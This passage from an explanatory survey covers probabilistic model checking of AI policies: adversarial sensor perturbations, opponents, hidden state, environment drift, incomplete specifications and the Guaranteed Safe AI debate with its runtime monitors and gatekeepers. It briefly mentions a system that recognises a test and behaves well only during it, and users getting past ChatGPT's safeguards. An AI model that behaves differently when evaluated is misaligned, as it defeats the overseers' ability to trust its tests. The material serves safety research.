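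The memory test checks only one extra step back, so it can miss older influences. For the household robot, the probability of forgetting is 0.089 after one safe trip and averages 0.050 after two or more. In 30 runs, that would mean about two mistakes in the first group and eight in the second, too few to establish a difference. The paper's accuracy results also come from synthetic data. In its main experiment, the predicted probability of success was within 0.053 of the observed one, but a true Markov chain generated all the runs. It is still unknown whether real agents would pass the tests.

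Predicates can also be uncertain themselves, for example when a program has to decide whether a message contains personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound holds however the predicates' errors are related. Suppose data leak only if two filters both fail, each with probability 0.05. The probability of a leak is 0.0025 if the failures are independent, but 0.05 if both filters fail on the same messages, so the bound must be at least 0.05. It still doesn't account for relevant facts that no predicate records.

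### How much of this work exists

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic, but only one, ProbGuard, is based on a probabilistic model.

The count of 38 studies is somewhat too low. A repeated search in September 2026 found eleven more that met the criteria, including AgentGuard, and the 38 include neither paper by Gross and colleagues. The evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

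## What can still go wrong after a policy passes?

A policy can still fail in use after passing a check with correct transition probabilities and exact arithmetic. It may misread its surroundings, meet an opponent whose moves the model represents as random, or act without seeing everything the model's states contain. The environment may change after the check, or the formula may leave out something the operator wanted.

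### Perturbed observations

In the induced Markov chain, the policy always receives the true state. Suppose the courier always carries 5 kg, and its network selects slow driving when the load sensor reads 5 kg or more and fast driving otherwise. The chain then contains only slow driving, and the policy passes with 0.980. But if the sensor can read 1 kg too low, the courier sometimes drives fast.

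*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) measures how much such errors can change the probability that a temporal property holds. For each state, the method collects every action the network would choose if one input were off by at most ε. These actions become the choices in an MDP, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities. A policy is (ε, α)-robust if no such error can change the probability by more than α. With an error of up to 1 kg, the courier's worst case is to always drive fast, which lowers the success probability by 0.033 to 0.947. The policy is therefore robust for α = 0.04, but in the worst case it no longer meets the requirement of 0.97.

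These are some of their results for trained policies:

| Input with an error | Event | No error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: fuel level, up to 2 units | runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 0 | 1 |
| Taxi: "done" marker, up to 1 | drives around forever with its second passenger | 0 | 0.44 |
| Taxi: "done" marker, up to 1 | drives around forever without picking up its second passenger | 0 | 0 |
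| Grid world: an obstacle's position, up to 1 cell | collision within 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.87 |

The same error in the "done" marker affects one property but not another, so each property needs its own robustness check.

Training on perturbed inputs can help, but only against the perturbations it includes. One perturbation of the "done" marker raised the probability of driving around forever with a passenger from 0 to 0.19. This perturbation had no effect after 5,000 more training episodes that included it, but perturbing any of the other inputs now changed the probability by 1. A retrained policy therefore has to go through the whole check again.

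The worst case assumes someone picks the most harmful error at every step. Random sensor noise is usually milder, and if its distribution is known, it can be included directly in the chain. A courier that drives fast in 10% of attempts because it misreads its load succeeds with probability 0.54/0.554 = 0.975, which still passes.

### Opponents

An MDP treats everything except the agent as chance. Suppose another robot shares the courier's road. When it cuts in, a slow attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.46 and crashes with probability 0.05. If it cuts in at random in 5% of attempts, a policy that always drives slowly succeeds with probability 0.498/0.51 = 0.976 and passes. If the other robot gains something by getting in the way and cuts in every time, the policy's success probability drops to 0.46/0.51 = 0.902.

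A stochastic game models this by giving each player its own choices, while the outcomes of those choices are still random. In a turn-based game, every state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes the highest probability that a player or group of players can guarantee whatever the others do. If the courier's policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices, so an ordinary MDP check is enough, and the minimum probability it computes is the one the policy guarantees.

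If all the players are trained networks, no choices remain. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) adds a variable to the PRISM model to record whose turn it is. In each state, COOL-MC queries the current player's network, and otherwise builds the Markov chain as it does for a single policy.

One test was a simplified Pokémon battle between two trained agents. Starting near the end of the battle, with 20 hit points and one healing item left, the full MDP had more than 31 million states and did not fit in memory. The chain had 6,720 states, and the first agent used its healing item with probability 0.65. A battle from the beginning was still too large to check within 24 hours. In another game, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. The chain had 199 states, and the collision probability was 0.36.

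These numbers hold only against the opponents in the check. With 5 hit points and no healing items, the first Pokémon agent wins with probability 0.34, but a stronger opponent could reduce this further. Leaving the opponent's choices open gives a result that covers every opponent, but it makes the model much larger and the result more pessimistic.

### Hidden state

Suppose the courier faces two gates. One leads to the goal and the other to a shaft, and both arrangements are equally likely. A policy that reads the arrangement from the model's state always picks the correct gate, so it succeeds with probability 1. The real courier has only a sensor that identifies the correct gate with probability 0.8. If it relies on the latest reading alone, it succeeds with probability at most 0.8.

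Memory helps if the sensor's errors are independent. A courier that takes readings until one gate leads by two readings succeeds with probability 16/17 = 0.941. If it waits for a lead of three, the probability is 64/65 = 0.985, which meets the requirement of 0.97. This second policy needs five memory states to store the current lead, from two ahead for the left gate to two ahead for the right.

The usual model for such problems is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a rule for what the agent observes in each state. Checking a finite-memory policy is in principle no harder than before, because the policy's memory state becomes part of the chain's state and the checker can solve the chain in polynomial time.

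Finding a good policy is much harder. The agent has to act on its belief, the probability it gives to each possible state, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. It is undecidable whether some policy stays safe with a probability above a given threshold, so no algorithm can answer this correctly for every POMDP.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows where the boundary lies when the transition probabilities are also uncertain. It treats the uncertainty as an opponent who picks the probabilities, and proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to a game with hidden state. The table covers the case where this opponent sees everything.

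| Question: can the agent ... | Agent sees the full state | Agent sees part of it |
|---|---|---|
| avoid a crash with at least a given probability? | decidable | undecidable |
| reach the goal with probability 1? | decidable | decidable in exponential time |
| keep returning to the depot with probability 1? | decidable | decidable in exponential time |
| eventually dock and stay docked with probability 1? | decidable | undecidable |

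It may still be possible to find a policy in a particular case, even though the general problem is undecidable. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if any policy exceeds a safety threshold, one with finite memory does too. A program could therefore test finite-memory policies in order of size and would eventually find one that works, if one exists. Otherwise, it would run forever.

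Their method, CPLUS, searches more selectively:

1. A planner simulates possible futures and suggests an action for a given history of observations.
2. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a policy with finite memory.
3. Storm computes the policy's probability of staying safe. If it is above the threshold, the search ends.
4. Otherwise Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. The algorithm looks for a point in them where the policy and the planner disagree, adds the planner's answer and builds a new policy.

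The planner gives no guarantee, but CPLUS returns only policies that have passed Storm's check. The search is certain to end if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and is safe enough by a small margin.

In one test, a robot that could not tell most cells apart had to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a policy with 53 memory states in 139 seconds. PAYNT, a tool that tries policies of increasing size, found none in ten minutes, while Storm's own method for POMDPs solved it in about a second. The ranking was different on 20 random grids where the robot had to avoid holes with probability above 0.5. PAYNT succeeded on 19 of them, since a single memory state was usually enough. CPLUS succeeded on eight and Storm on none. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using CPLUS alongside the other tools.

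### A changed environment

The courier passed under a model in which slow driving has a crash probability of 0.01. If winter raises that probability to 0.02 and lowers the chance of reaching the goal to 0.49, the success probability falls to 0.49/0.51 = 0.961. The courier then no longer meets the requirement, although the earlier result is still correct for the original model.

The verdict would have changed at a crash probability of about 0.0153. If this limit is reported with the result, the operator knows when the result stops being valid. With an interval MDP, the result can be reported with limits on several probabilities at once.

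Someone then has to notice that the limit has been crossed. A monitor could use the betting test behind confidence sequences to test whether the crash probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02. At 95% confidence, it would need roughly 800 attempts on average to detect the change, and about 16 would end in a crash. Monitoring frequent warning signs, such as skidding, would be faster than counting crashes.

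The deployed system can also cause the change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the safety estimate based on those miles may no longer hold.

### A formula that leaves something out

The formula P≥0.97[¬crash U goal] sets no deadline for reaching the goal. Suppose the courier can also crawl, and each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and crashes with probability 0.00001.

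| Policy | Reaches the goal eventually | Within ten attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.980 | 0.980 | 2 |
| Always crawl | 0.990 | 0.010 | 990 |

Crawling has a higher probability of satisfying the formula than slow driving, so a program that maximises this probability would choose crawling. The customer would then almost certainly not get the parcel that day. Slow driving satisfies the bounded formula P≥0.97[¬crash U≤10 goal], but crawling does not.

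Other omissions are harder to see. If "goal" means that the courier has reached the address, it is true even if the parcel fell off on the way. The model has no variable for the parcel, so no formula can refer to it. The model also leaves out pedestrians, so a policy that endangered them would get the same score as an otherwise identical policy that didn't.

Checking several requirements together, such as a deadline and the average duration, exposes some of these mistakes. It also helps to check a policy that ought to fail, because if it passes, the formula is wrong. These checks catch only failures that someone has thought of and that the model can represent.

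### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that base the safety of advanced AI on the same three parts that a model checker uses. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or, in the weakest form, an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases.

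Their reason is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

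Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that any such proof is about a simplified representation of the world. For example, engineers could verify that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that it would land. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time identifying specific threats.

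*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and a proof that covers the whole range covers the true value too. Interval MDPs apply this idea to probabilities.

Intervals work well for uncertainty about things the model already contains. A wide enough interval for the crash probability accounts for an icy road, but not for a forklift if the model has no state for one. Wide intervals also make the result less conclusive. With a crash probability anywhere between 0.004 and 0.02, model checking could not determine whether the courier's requirement of 0.97 was met.

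To handle the remaining errors, the proponents suggest a run-time monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees may hold only for short periods, because before each step the verifier would need to show only that the backup could still bring the system to safety over the next few steps. This requires a reliable backup, such as a courier stopping at the roadside, and a monitor that reacts before the damage is done, since some actions cannot be undone.

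Critics also argue that nobody can write a specification that covers everything "safe" means in an open environment. Proponents reply that it is enough to rule out certain dangerous states in a particular application, which does not require a formula for human values. They accept that this will not work for chatbots, because language is too open a domain, or where the outcome depends on what individual people do. They expect it to work for power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

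That concession removes much of the disagreement about what is technically possible. The two sides still disagree about whether guarantees in such areas would do much against the most serious risks. Dickson doubts they would, because he does not expect guarantees even for simpler threats, such as drones harming people. The proponents argue that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could cause.

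They also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson accepts that it will speed up proofs but thinks modelling and specification are harder steps. The proponents expect AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in specifications, with people reviewing the results.

### What has been built since

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

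The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine teams that received funding for applications. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, lead a project that uses PRISM to check AI systems for business processes. The other team is developing safeguards for multi-agent reinforcement learning in the power grid, where millions of car batteries and heat pumps may have to coordinate. Its researchers say the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting the technique.

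The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published as the new director in May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that general AI agents can use. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

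Applications in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now start with cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The tools are still meant to cover random and physical systems, with requirements written in probabilistic temporal logic. The programme ends in late 2027.

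The clearest success has also been in software, though it came from outside the programme. Google DeepMind has proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines for the mathematics behind the protocol and 5.3 million lines to verify the program's instructions. They flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The project took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. One of the researchers said the method was still a long way from covering all software.

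The agents also drafted the specification and the processor model, the steps Dickson expected to be hardest. This is evidence against his view for software, but it is little evidence about physical systems, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does, while nobody can look up how often a courier will crash on an icy road.
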